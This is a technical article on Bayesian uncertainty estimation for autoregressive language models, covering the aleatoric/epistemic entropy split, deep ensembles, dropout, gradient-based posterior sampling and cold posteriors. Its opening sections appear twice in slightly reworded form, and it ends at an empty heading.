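# Estimating uncertainty in autoregressive models from a posterior over predictors

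## What a single next-token distribution leaves out

An autoregressive model gives a sequence a probability by predicting each element from the elements before it. In text the elements are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Large language models and many translation and speech recognition systems work this way. At each step the model takes the tokens so far (the context) and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A chatbot writes an answer by drawing one token from that distribution, adding it to the context and repeating.

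The reason for going token by token is size. A vocabulary of K tokens allows K^L different sequences of length L, far too many to score one by one. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, therefore write the probability of an output y, given an input x, as a product of next-token probabilities:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

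A predictor is a rule that maps every context to a distribution over the next token, so it also determines the probability of every whole sequence.

Ordinary training adjusts a neural network's weights to lower the log loss, which is the average negative log probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. It produces one predictor with a single set of weights, which statisticians call a point estimate. Other weights might have fitted the training text about as well but made different predictions on inputs that the text did not cover, and the point estimate does not record these alternatives.

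A next-token distribution can be spread out because the model lacks knowledge or because the text has many natural continuations, and the distribution alone does not distinguish the two causes. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with two prompts about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a model that spreads its probability there lacks a fact. "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, so the spread would remain however large the model and however much data it had. Both causes can also act at once. In an example from *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024), a model asked about digit 5641 of π may give "That is 7" a low probability because it has not learned the digit, or because a good answer could equally begin "Sure, it's an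 odd number".

### Keeping more than one predictor

The Bayesian remedy is to keep a whole class of predictors and a weight for each. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, set this up for sequences in a form that needs very little machinery. Every predictor ν in the class starts with a prior weight w(ν), and the weights sum to 1. Once some tokens have arrived, each predictor's new weight is its old weight times the probability that it gave to the data so far, rescaled so that the weights again sum to 1:

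w(ν | data) ∝ w(ν) × ν(data)

The result is the posterior. If two predictors start level and one gave the data twice the probability that the other did, it ends with twice the weight. To predict the next token, one averages the predictors' distributions using the current weights:

ξ(next token | data) = Σ w(ν | data) × ν(next token | data)

This average is the posterior predictive distribution, which Cohen and colleagues call the Bayes mixture. The mixture is itself an autoregressive model, which causes trouble later. Multiplying its next-token probabilities along a sequence, with the weights updated after each token, gives the prior-weighted average of the probabilities that the individual predictors gave to the whole sequence.

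The class of predictors can have two members or infinitely many. Solomonoff induction uses every computable predictor and halves the prior weight for each extra bit of program length, but it is uncomputable. For neural networks, the class is usually all settings of the weights of one architecture, and the exact posterior still can't be computed in practice. Malinin and Gales explain that practitioners instead approximate the posterior and draw an ensemble from the approximation. The ensemble is a finite set of trained models used in place of samples from the exact posterior.

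### Two cases with the same next token

Suppose that the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B.

In case 1, a single predictor gives A and B probability 0.5 each, whatever came before. In case 2, there are two equally weighted predictors. One gives A probability 1 at every step ("always A"), and the other gives B probability 1 at every step ("always B"). Their average gives each token probability 0.5, which is the same next-token distribution as in case 1.

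The two cases give different probabilities for ten As in a row. In case 1, the probability is 0.5 multiplied by itself ten times, or 1/1024. In case 2, "always A" gives the run probability 1 and "always B" gives it 0, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities token by token gives the same result, because the first A has probability 0.5 and reduces the weight of "always B" to zero, so each of the next nine As has probability 1. Without this update, the weights would stay at one half and case 2 would also give 1/1024.

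In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) make the same point with two coins, one fair and one that lands either always heads or always tails, and show that the difference matters for decisions. To get as many heads as possible, the best policy is to flip the unknown coin first, then stay with it if it shows heads and switch to the fair one if it shows tails. Over ten flips, this gives 7.25 heads on average, against 5 from the fair coin alone. The single-flip probabilities are 50:50 for both coins, so they give no reason to prefer either.

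The effect does not depend on the even split. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares a belief that a coin lands heads two times in three with a belief that it always lands heads (probability 2/3) or always lands tails (probability 1/3). A single tail has probability 1/3 under both beliefs, but ten tails in a row have probability 1/59,049 under the first and 1/3 under the second. Tosses of a known coin are independent, but when we don't know which coin we have, each toss gives us information about the others. The paper shows how this affects decisions with the example of a film service that must recommend two films to a customer who could be either of two types. Two of the films each have a 62% chance of pleasing the customer. Two others each have a 50% chance, but one is almost certain to please the first type and the other the second type. Ranking films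 one at a time selects the first pair, and the customer dislikes both films more than 10% of the time, which almost never happens with the second pair.

### Splitting the entropy of one token

Aleatoric uncertainty (relating to chance) would remain even if the right predictor were known, as with the fair coin. More data or a better model could remove epistemic uncertainty (relating to knowledge), as with the coin that has either two heads or two tails. Malinin and Gales call these "data uncertainty" and "knowledge uncertainty".

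The standard way to put numbers on them uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution p is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A certain outcome has entropy 0, and an even choice between two outcomes has entropy ln 2, or 0.693. Given a set of predictors and their weights, the total uncertainty about the next token is the entropy of the posterior predictive distribution. The aleatoric part is the entropy of each predictor's own distribution, averaged over the predictors. The difference is the mutual information between the token and the choice of predictor, and it serves as the epistemic part:

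mutual information = H(average distribution) − average of H(each distribution)

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) gives the most natural interpretation of this quantity, as the drop in uncertainty about the outcome that would come from knowing the model's parameters. It also measures disagreement, since it equals the average divergence of the individual predictors from their mean. It is zero exactly when every predictor with nonzero weight gives the same distribution. The values for the two cases are as follows.

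| | Case 1: one predictor, 0.5 each | Case 2: "always A" and "always B" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next token is A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total uncertainty (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy of the predictors | 0.693 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.693 |
| Probability of ten As in a row | 1/1024 | 1/2 |
| Total uncertainty after one A | 0.693 | 0 |

Most real situations lie in between. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) examines two predictors, one certain of the first outcome and the other moving gradually from the first outcome to the second. At the halfway point, the second predictor assigns 0.5 to each outcome, and the average of the two predictors is 0.75 and 0.25. Total uncertainty is then 0.562 nats, of which 0.347 is aleatoric and 0.216 epistemic (the parts don't sum exactly because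 of rounding). The paper also proves that with N equally weighted predictors and C possible outcomes, mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the smaller of N and C. Case 2 reaches this limit for two predictors, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would not raise it.

The formula goes back to 1950s work on the design of experiments. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), Depeweg and colleagues formalized the split in 2018. It is now standard in active learning, where a system chooses which examples people should label next, and in detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs of a kind the training data did not cover.

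Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that people read too much into the labels on the two terms. The average entropy of the current predictors is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited further data, and it can be far off. In the A/B example, suppose the two predictors are "always A" and "always B" but the actual source is a fair coin. The calculation gives an aleatoric part of 0, when the true figure is 0.693. Once one A and one B have appeared, both predictors have given the data probability zero, so the posterior is undefined. The decomposition is exact for a given class of predictors and their weights, but whether it also describes the actual source depends on whether the class contains something close to the truth.

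### One network can already contain the average

There is a good argument that a single trained network's probabilities do not always reflect chance alone, as they do in case 1. Suppose that many different sources produced the training sequences, and that nothing in the data names the source. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) shows that the network's expected log loss exceeds that of the Bayes mixture over sources by exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the distributions coincide. Lowering the loss therefore brings the network closer to the mixture. If half the training sequences are all As and half are all Bs, an ideal network gives each letter a probability of 0.5 for the first token and then predicts with certainty that the first letter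 will repeat, so one set of weights reproduces the whole of case 2.

Experiments on small problems closely match exact Bayesian calculations. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained a two-layer transformer (the network design behind current language models) on sequences of coin flips whose bias, the chance of a one, was equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. They trained another on sequences with biases drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. On test sequences with bias 0.2 or 0.8, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. An exact Bayesian calculation gives a difference of 2.290 bits, which agrees well within the statistical error of 0.015.

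That coin also shows how the two kinds of uncertainty combine in a single prediction. Before any flip, the mixture gives a 1 probability 0.5. The total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, of which 0.500 is aleatoric, since either bias alone has that entropy, and 0.193 is epistemic. After the first flip gives a 1, the weight on the 0.8 bias rises to 0.8 and the predicted probability of another 1 becomes 0.68. The epistemic part falls to 0.126 and the aleatoric part stays at 0.500. The network outputs only the probabilities 0.68 and 0.32, which are the same as those for a coin with a known bias of 0.68.

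The argument is weaker for large language models, though I don't think it is weak. Genewein and colleagues list reasons such models could fall short of the Bayesian ideal, including limited data, imperfect optimisation and inputs unlike the training text. No one has an exact Bayesian answer to compare models of that size with.

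## What a single next-token distribution leaves out

An autoregressive model assigns a probability to a sequence by predicting each element from those before it. In text the elements are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Large language models and many translation and speech recognition systems work this way. At each step the model takes the tokens so far (the context) and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A chatbot writes an answer by drawing one token from that distribution, adding it to the context and repeating.

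The reason for going token by token is size. A vocabulary of K tokens allows K^L different sequences of length L, far too many to score one by one. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, therefore write the probability of an output y, given an input x, as a product of next-token probabilities:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

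A predictor is a rule that maps every context to a distribution over the next token, so it also determines the probability of every whole sequence.

Ordinary training adjusts a neural network's weights to lower the log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The result is one predictor, defined by a single set of weights that statisticians call a point estimate. Other weights might have fitted the training text about as well and still give different predictions on inputs that the text did not cover, but the point estimate does not record these alternatives.

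A next-token distribution can be spread out because the model lacks knowledge or because the text could naturally continue in many ways. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two prompts about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a model that spreads its probability there lacks a fact. "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, so the spread would remain no matter how large the model was or how much data it had. Sometimes we cannot tell the cause from the probability alone. In an example from *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024), a model asked about digit 5641 of π may give "That is 7" a low probability because it has not learned the digit, or because a good answer could equally begin "Sure, it's an odd number".

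### Keeping more than one predictor

The Bayesian remedy is to keep a whole class of predictors and a weight for each. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, set this up for sequences with very little machinery. Every predictor ν in the class starts with a prior weight w(ν), and the weights sum to 1. Once some tokens have arrived, each predictor's new weight is its prior weight times the probability that it gave to the data so far, rescaled so that the weights again sum to 1:

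w(ν | data) ∝ w(ν) × ν(data)

The result is the posterior. If two predictors start level and one gave the data twice the probability that the other did, it ends with twice the weight. To predict the next token, one averages the predictors' distributions using the current weights:

ξ(next token | data) = Σ w(ν | data) × ν(next token | data)

This average is the posterior predictive distribution, which Cohen and colleagues call the Bayes mixture. The mixture is itself an autoregressive model. The product of its next-token probabilities along a sequence, with the weights updated after each token, equals the prior-weighted average of the probabilities that the individual predictors gave to the whole sequence.

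The class of predictors can have two members or infinitely many. In Solomonoff induction, which can't be computed, the class contains every computable predictor, and the prior weight halves with each extra bit of program length. For neural networks, the class is usually all weight settings of one architecture, and computing the exact posterior is still infeasible. Malinin and Gales explain that practitioners instead approximate the posterior and draw an ensemble from the approximation. The ensemble is a finite set of trained models used in place of samples from the exact posterior.

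### Two cases with the same next token

Suppose that the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B.

In case 1, a single predictor gives A and B probability 0.5 each, whatever came before. In case 2, there are two predictors with equal weights. One always gives A probability 1, and the other always gives B probability 1. Their average gives A and B probability 0.5 each, so the next-token distribution is the same as in case 1.

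The probability of ten As in a row differs between the two cases. In case 1 it is 0.5^10, or 1/1024. In case 2, "always A" gives the run probability 1 and "always B" gives it probability 0, so the average is 0.5. Calculating token by token gives the same result, because the first A has probability 0.5 and observing it reduces the weight of "always B" to zero, so each of the next nine As has probability 1. If the weights stayed at one half instead of being updated after each token, case 2 would also give 1/1024.

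*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses the same example with two coins, one fair and one that lands either always heads or always tails, to show why the difference matters for decisions. If the aim is to collect as many heads as possible, the best policy is to flip the unknown coin first, stay with it if it lands heads and otherwise switch to the fair one. Over ten flips, this yields 7.25 heads on average, against 5 from the fair coin alone. The single-flip probabilities are 50:50 for both coins, so they give no reason to prefer either.

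The same effect occurs when the split is uneven. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two beliefs about a coin. Under the first, the coin lands heads two times in three. Under the second, it either always lands heads (probability 2/3) or always lands tails (probability 1/3). A single tail has probability 1/3 under both, but ten tails in a row have probability 1/59,049 under the first and 1/3 under the second. The tosses would be independent for someone who knew the coin's bias, but without that knowledge, each toss gives information about all the others.

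Wen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a film service that must recommend two films to a customer who could be either of two types. Two of the films each have a 62% chance of pleasing the customer. The other two each have only a 50% chance, but one is almost certain to please the first type of customer and the other is almost certain to please the second. Ranking films by their individual chances selects the first pair, but more than 10% of the time neither of those films pleases the customer, whereas at least one film in the second pair almost always does.

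### Splitting the entropy of one token

Aleatoric uncertainty (relating to chance) would remain even with the right predictor, as with the fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty (relating to knowledge) is what more data or a better model could remove, as with the coin that has either two heads or two tails. Malinin and Gales call these "data uncertainty" and "knowledge uncertainty".

The standard way to put numbers on them uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution p is:

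H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A certain outcome has entropy 0, and an even choice between two outcomes has entropy ln 2, or 0.693. Given a set of predictors and their weights, the total uncertainty about the next token is the entropy of the posterior predictive distribution. The aleatoric part is the entropy of each predictor's own distribution, averaged over the predictors. The difference is the mutual information between the token and the choice of predictor, and it serves as the epistemic part:

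mutual information = H(average distribution) − average of H(each distribution)

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) gives the most natural reading of this quantity, as the drop in uncertainty about the outcome that would come from knowing the model's parameters. It also measures disagreement among the predictors, and it is zero exactly when every predictor with nonzero weight gives the same distribution. The values for the two cases are as follows.

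| | Case 1: one predictor, 0.5 each | Case 2: "always A" and "always B" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next token is A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total uncertainty (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy of the predictors (nats) | 0.693 | 0 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0 | 0.693 |
| Probability of ten As in a row | 1/1024 | 1/2 |
| Total uncertainty after one A (nats) | 0.693 | 0 |

Most real situations lie in between. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) examines two predictors, one certain of the first outcome and the other moving gradually from the first outcome to the second. Halfway along, the second predictor assigns 0.5 to each outcome, and the average is 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Total uncertainty is then about 0.56 nats, of which 0.35 is aleatoric and 0.22 epistemic, after rounding.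 The paper also proves that with N equally weighted predictors and C possible outcomes, mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the smaller of N and C. Case 2 reaches this limit for two predictors, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would not raise it.

According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), Depeweg and colleagues formalized the split in 2018. The split is now standard in active learning, where a system chooses which examples people should label next, and in detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs of a kind the training data did not cover.

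Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that people read too much into the labels on the two terms. The average entropy of the current predictors only estimates how much uncertainty would remain after unlimited further data, and the estimate can be far off. In the A/B example, suppose the two predictors are "always A" and "always B" but the actual source is a fair coin. The calculation gives an aleatoric part of 0, when the true figure is 0.693. Once both an A and a B have appeared, each predictor has given the data probability zero, so there are no predictors left to average. The decomposition is exact for a given class of predictors and their weights, but whether it also describes the world depends on whether the class contains something close to the truth.

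### One network can already contain the average

There is a good argument that a single trained network does not always behave like case 1, where the probabilities reflect chance alone. Suppose that many different sources produced the training sequences and that nothing in the data names the source. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that the network's expected log loss exceeds that of the Bayes mixture over sources by exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero only when they are the same. Lowering the loss therefore brings the network's predictions closer to the mixture's. If half the training sequences are all As and half are all Bs, an ideal network reproduces the whole of case 2 with one set of weights, giving A and B probability 0.5 each for the first token and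 then giving probability 1 to a repeat of that token.

Experiments on small problems agree closely with exact Bayesian prediction. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained a two-layer transformer (the network design behind current language models) on sequences of zeros and ones in which the chance of a one was either 0.2 or 0.8, both equally likely. They trained a second transformer on sequences in which that chance was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. On test sequences where the chance was 0.2 or 0.8, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The corresponding difference between the exact Bayesian predictors is 2.290 bits, so the two results agree well within the statistical error of 0.015 bits.

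That source also shows how a next-token distribution combines the two kinds of uncertainty. Before any token, the mixture gives a one probability 0.5. The total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, of which 0.500 is aleatoric (the entropy of either bias alone) and 0.193 is epistemic. After a single one, the weight on the 0.8 bias rises to 0.8 and the predicted probability of another one rises to 0.68. The epistemic part falls to 0.126 and the aleatoric part stays at 0.500. A network that has learned to predict this source outputs only the probabilities 0.68 and 0.32, the same as it would for a coin with a known bias of 0.68.

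For large language models the match is rougher and harder to check. Genewein and colleagues list reasons such models could fall short of the Bayesian ideal, including limited data, imperfect optimisation and inputs unlike the training text. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested models up to GPT-4 on simple synthetic data and found that in some settings the predictions violated a consistency condition that any Bayesian learner must meet. But the difficulty does not depend on an exact match. A network that learned from many sources, and has too little context to identify the current one, will predict best by spreading its probability over them, and that part of the spread is epistemic.

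Comparing several such networks may not reveal this epistemic uncertainty. Two networks that have learned the mixture give the same 0.5 for the first token, so the mutual information between them is 0. More generally, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) points out that the average entropy of an ensemble's members includes any epistemic uncertainty they all share. Falck and colleagues note that one-step predictions cannot identify the hidden distribution over a coin's bias, but whole sampled continuations can. This is the idea behind using simulation to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

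Even when a model is well calibrated, its next-token distribution does not separate randomness in the text from information the model misses. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that tokens it gives a 70% probability come next 70% of the time. A calibrated predictor may give heads 50% because the coin is fair or, in an example from Johnson and colleagues, because it lumps together two coins with opposite biases. A predictor that ignores the context and always returns the overall frequency of each token is also perfectly calibrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prove that the average next-token entropy of a calibrated model equals the aleatoric uncertainty of the text plus the information in the context that the predictions miss. A single model gives only this sum, and splitting it requires the entropy of the text itself, which is generally unknown.

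Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is useful because they call for different remedies. When a request is ambiguous, a system should ask what the user meant; when it lacks a fact, it should look the fact up or pass the question on, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends. A position paper, *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), objects that two numbers per output cannot capture an exchange that runs over many turns. The objection has merit because uncertainty is irreducible only relative to the information at hand, and a clarifying question can remove uncertainty that had looked like chance. The labels therefore depend on context, but the difference between 1/1024 and 1/2 remains.

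A single next-token distribution cannot show that difference. Sampling whole continuations from one model can sometimes reveal it. Another approach uses the disagreement between several plausible predictors. Because people act on whole answers, disagreement over single tokens must be converted into a score for the whole sequence. That score must be tested on cases where the truth is known before a system can use it to decide whether to act, ask or abstain.

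## Obtaining several plausible models by retraining, dropout or sampling

Measuring disagreement requires several predictors, and ordinary training returns one. The posterior would supply the others. With its scaling factor written out, the posterior probability of a setting θ of the network's weights is

p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) × p(θ) / p(data)

where p(θ) is the prior. The numerator is simple to compute for any one setting, since it takes a single run through the training data. The denominator is the prior-weighted average of p(data | θ) over all possible settings. As Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, explain, a large network has too many weights for anyone to compute it. Trying only two values for each of 300 weights would take about 10^90 runs through the training data, and current networks have millions or billions of weights.

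Practical methods therefore average over a short list of settings, θ₁ to θ_M:

P(y | x) ≈ (1/M) × Σ P(y | x, θₘ)

The methods differ in how they produce the list, what it costs, and how closely it resembles a set of draws from the posterior.

### Training the network several times

Training a deep ensemble is the most direct way to obtain several plausible models. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) starts M copies of a network (M = 5 by default) from different random weights, trains each on the full dataset in a different random order, and averages their predicted probabilities. The copies end up with different weights because the loss has many low points, and the starting weights and data order determine which one each copy reaches.

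An older technique, bagging, also gives each copy a different training set, drawn at random with replacement from the original. Each copy then sees only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse.

Training every copy on the same data leaves out the uncertainty due to the data, since a different sample would also have produced different predictions. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* measures this uncertainty on four classification tasks by training ensembles on both the original data and randomly reweighted versions of it. The mutual information due to the data was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the part due to random seeds, or very roughly 17% to 35% of the total. Ordinary deep ensembles recovered most of the part due to seeds, with estimates 0.83 to 0.94 times as large. The only text model in the study was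 a news classifier with 14.5 million parameters, far smaller than current language models.

### Getting several models from one training run

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed, keeps using dropout at prediction time. The network runs T times, each time with a new random selection of units switched off, and the results are averaged. This needs only one training run and one stored set of weights. *UPLME* (2025) applies Monte Carlo dropout to a language model that scores the empathy in a text.

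In an autoregressive model, each selection of units defines one predictor, so the selection must stay fixed for the whole sequence. Drawing a new selection at every token would mix predictors within one answer. This is the mistake that changes the probability from 1/2 to 1/1024 in the A/B example.

The Bayesian reading of dropout is also open to doubt. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that a posterior has to depend on the training data, whereas engineers often fix the dropout rate in advance. They find it more plausible to see dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on robot control, notes that the method also does not carry over directly to pretrained models that were trained without dropout.

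Other methods use the weights at or near the end of a single training run. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights from several late points in the run. This produces only one predictor, so there is no disagreement between models to measure. Its extension, SWAG, fits a Gaussian to the recorded weights and draws new weights from it. The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the final weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss there. Computing the curvature takes one more pass through the data.

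A full Gaussian over d weights needs about d² numbers to describe how the weights vary together. For 218 million weights, that is nearly 5 × 10^16 numbers. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024) explains that in practice people use simplified versions, most commonly one that treats the weights as independent. Every draw also comes from near one solution, so these methods miss more distant alternatives.

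### Sampling with noisy gradient steps

Sampling methods let the weights wander in such a way that, over a long run, they visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The simplest version for large datasets is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step changes the weights as follows:

θ_new = θ + (ε/N) × ∇ log p(θ | data) + √(2ε/N) × ζ

Here ε is the step size, N is the number of training examples, and ζ is a fresh set of independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The symbol ∇ is the gradient, which points in the direction where the posterior rises fastest. The incomputable p(data) does not affect the gradient because it is the same for every θ.

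Without the last term, this is ordinary gradient descent and the weights settle at a peak of the posterior. The noise pushes them away from the peak, the gradient pulls them back, and the balance determines their spread. For example, a single weight might have a posterior, after 100 examples, that is a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 0.1. With ε = 0.1, each step shrinks the weight by 10% and adds noise with standard deviation 0.045. The weight's long-run standard deviation around 0 is then 0.103, close to the correct 0.1, and smaller steps reduce the excess.

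Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would be too slow, so the algorithm estimates it from a small random batch. This adds unwanted noise, but the variance of that noise shrinks with the square of the step size, faster than the variance of the deliberate noise. Gradually reducing the step size therefore removes the error in theory. In practice, researchers often keep the step size constant and accept some bias.

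Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) adds momentum. The gradient and the noise change a velocity, friction slows it down, and the velocity moves the weights.

A single run, or chain, can provide many samples, but neighbouring samples are nearly identical and the chain may never leave the region where it started. One can instead run several chains from different starting points and keep the final weights of each. Duffield and colleagues note that this is a deep ensemble with noise added during training. In their two-dimensional example with two peaks, parallel chains found both peaks and captured the spread within each. A deep ensemble found both peaks but showed no spread within either, and a single chain explored one peak well but struggled to reach the other.

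The costs compare as follows.

| Method | Training | Sets of weights stored | Forward passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of M networks | M runs | M | M |
| Monte Carlo dropout, T repeats | 1 run, using dropout | 1 | T |
| SWA | 1 run | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian with independent weights, S draws | 1 run plus a little more | 2 (means and variances) | S |
| One sampling chain, S samples | 1 long run | S | S |
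| M parallel sampling chains | M runs | M | M |

### Whether a deep ensemble is Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian method. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes the class of predictors contains the true one and shifts its weight towards the single best member. An ensemble combines predictors, which can work better when the class does not contain the true predictor.

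Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that the separately trained networks in an ensemble serve as rough samples from the posterior, because the posterior puts most of its probability near the parameter settings that fit the data best. But Wild and colleagues concluded in 2024 that such ensembles are not Bayesian unless their members are trained together, with an added term that pushes them apart.

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, make the strongest claim, that a deep ensemble averages over an exact posterior. Their argument relies on empirical Bayes, which learns the prior from the data. Suppose that all M networks fit the training data equally well, at the maximum possible likelihood. A prior with probability 1/M on each network then makes the data as probable as any prior can. Because the networks have equal likelihoods, updating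 this prior on the data leaves each probability at 1/M, so averaging the networks' predictions with equal weights is averaging over the posterior.

The proof is sound but guarantees little about uncertainty. A prior that puts all its probability on one best-fitting network is also optimal, and under that prior the mutual information is zero. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not identify which optimal prior gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that such priors may be too strong.

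A more useful test compares ensembles with a very accurate sample from the posterior. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) produced such a sample for small image and text classifiers with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, using the full dataset at every step. The computation ran on 512 of Google's TPU chips, and drawing a single set of weights can take tens of thousands of passes through the data. The predictions of deep ensembles were about as close to this reference as those of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, and closer than those of standard variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior by optimisation. All the methods that needed less computation still gave noticeably different predictions from the reference.

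The difference can be large on unfamiliar inputs, where it matters most. In *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*, Liang, Lukens and colleagues (2025) trained networks on handwritten digits from 0 to 7 and tested them on unfamiliar inputs, including 8s, 9s and random noise. The average mutual information on those inputs was 0.122 for a ten-member deep ensemble and 0.713 for a long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run. An 80-member ensemble reached only 0.133, so the shortfall did not come from having too few networks.

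The gap between deep ensembles and sampling was smaller for ranking inputs from less to more uncertain, which is all many applications need. Ranking is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5. Liang and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict from uncertainty measures whether an answer was unreliable. Its AUROC was 0.855 with a deep ensemble and 0.885 with a sampler of the same size that took about as long to run. Deep ensembles thus seem better at ranking cases than at estimating the amount of uncertainty.

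### Cold posteriors

Approximating the posterior closely is worthwhile only if the posterior predicts well. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that it often did not. They raised the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature, and rescaled it. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and lower temperatures concentrate it around the best-fitting weights, as if each training example had appeared 1/T times, though the prior sharpens too. In the Langevin rule, this multiplies the variance of the noise by T.

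For an image classifier and a film review classifier, averaging over samples at T = 1 gave worse predictions than one ordinarily trained network. Cooling the posterior improved the predictions. The image classifier improved markedly below T = 0.1, and the review classifier did best between about T = 0.01 and 0.2. At T = 0.1, 50,000 images count as if they were 500,000. Cooling is a serious problem for measuring epistemic uncertainty because it makes the samples disagree less. If the temperature is chosen to improve accuracy, the spread of the samples no longer follows from the prior and the data.

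Later work traced much of the effect to how researchers had set up the models. One cause is data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, such as mirrored ones. These copies change the effective likelihood in a way that has no clear probabilistic meaning. Izmailov and colleagues used the same kinds of network without augmentation and found that T = 1 was close to optimal.

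The likelihood is another cause. Suppose an image could belong to any of 100 classes and every combination of class probabilities is equally plausible beforehand. After seeing one label, the expected probability of that class is only 2/101, or about 2%. That is too low for benchmark datasets, where people have usually checked the labels, though it would be sensible if labels were very noisy. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) uses this calculation to show how the standard set-up can overstate aleatoric uncertainty. Cooling compensates by counting the label more than once, but a likelihood that assumes cleaner labels can compensate without cooling.

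The cold posterior effect may have no single cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced it with each of these three factors separately. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), drawing on work by Yijie Zhang and colleagues, proves that the effect appears only when the posterior underfits, meaning it fits even the training data less well than it could.

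Crude approximations to the posterior can also produce the cold posterior effect. On the film reviews, Duffield and colleagues found a strong effect with Gaussian approximations but a very mild one with SGHMC. With parallel chains, lowering the temperature made predictions worse. At T = 0, the chains become an ordinary deep ensemble.

Together these results suggest that the problems came mostly from the models and approximations, and much less from averaging over a posterior. But the experiments were mainly on classifiers with one clean label per input. Text often has many acceptable continuations, so the results may not carry over to next-token prediction.

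### Ten versions of one layer of Llama 3

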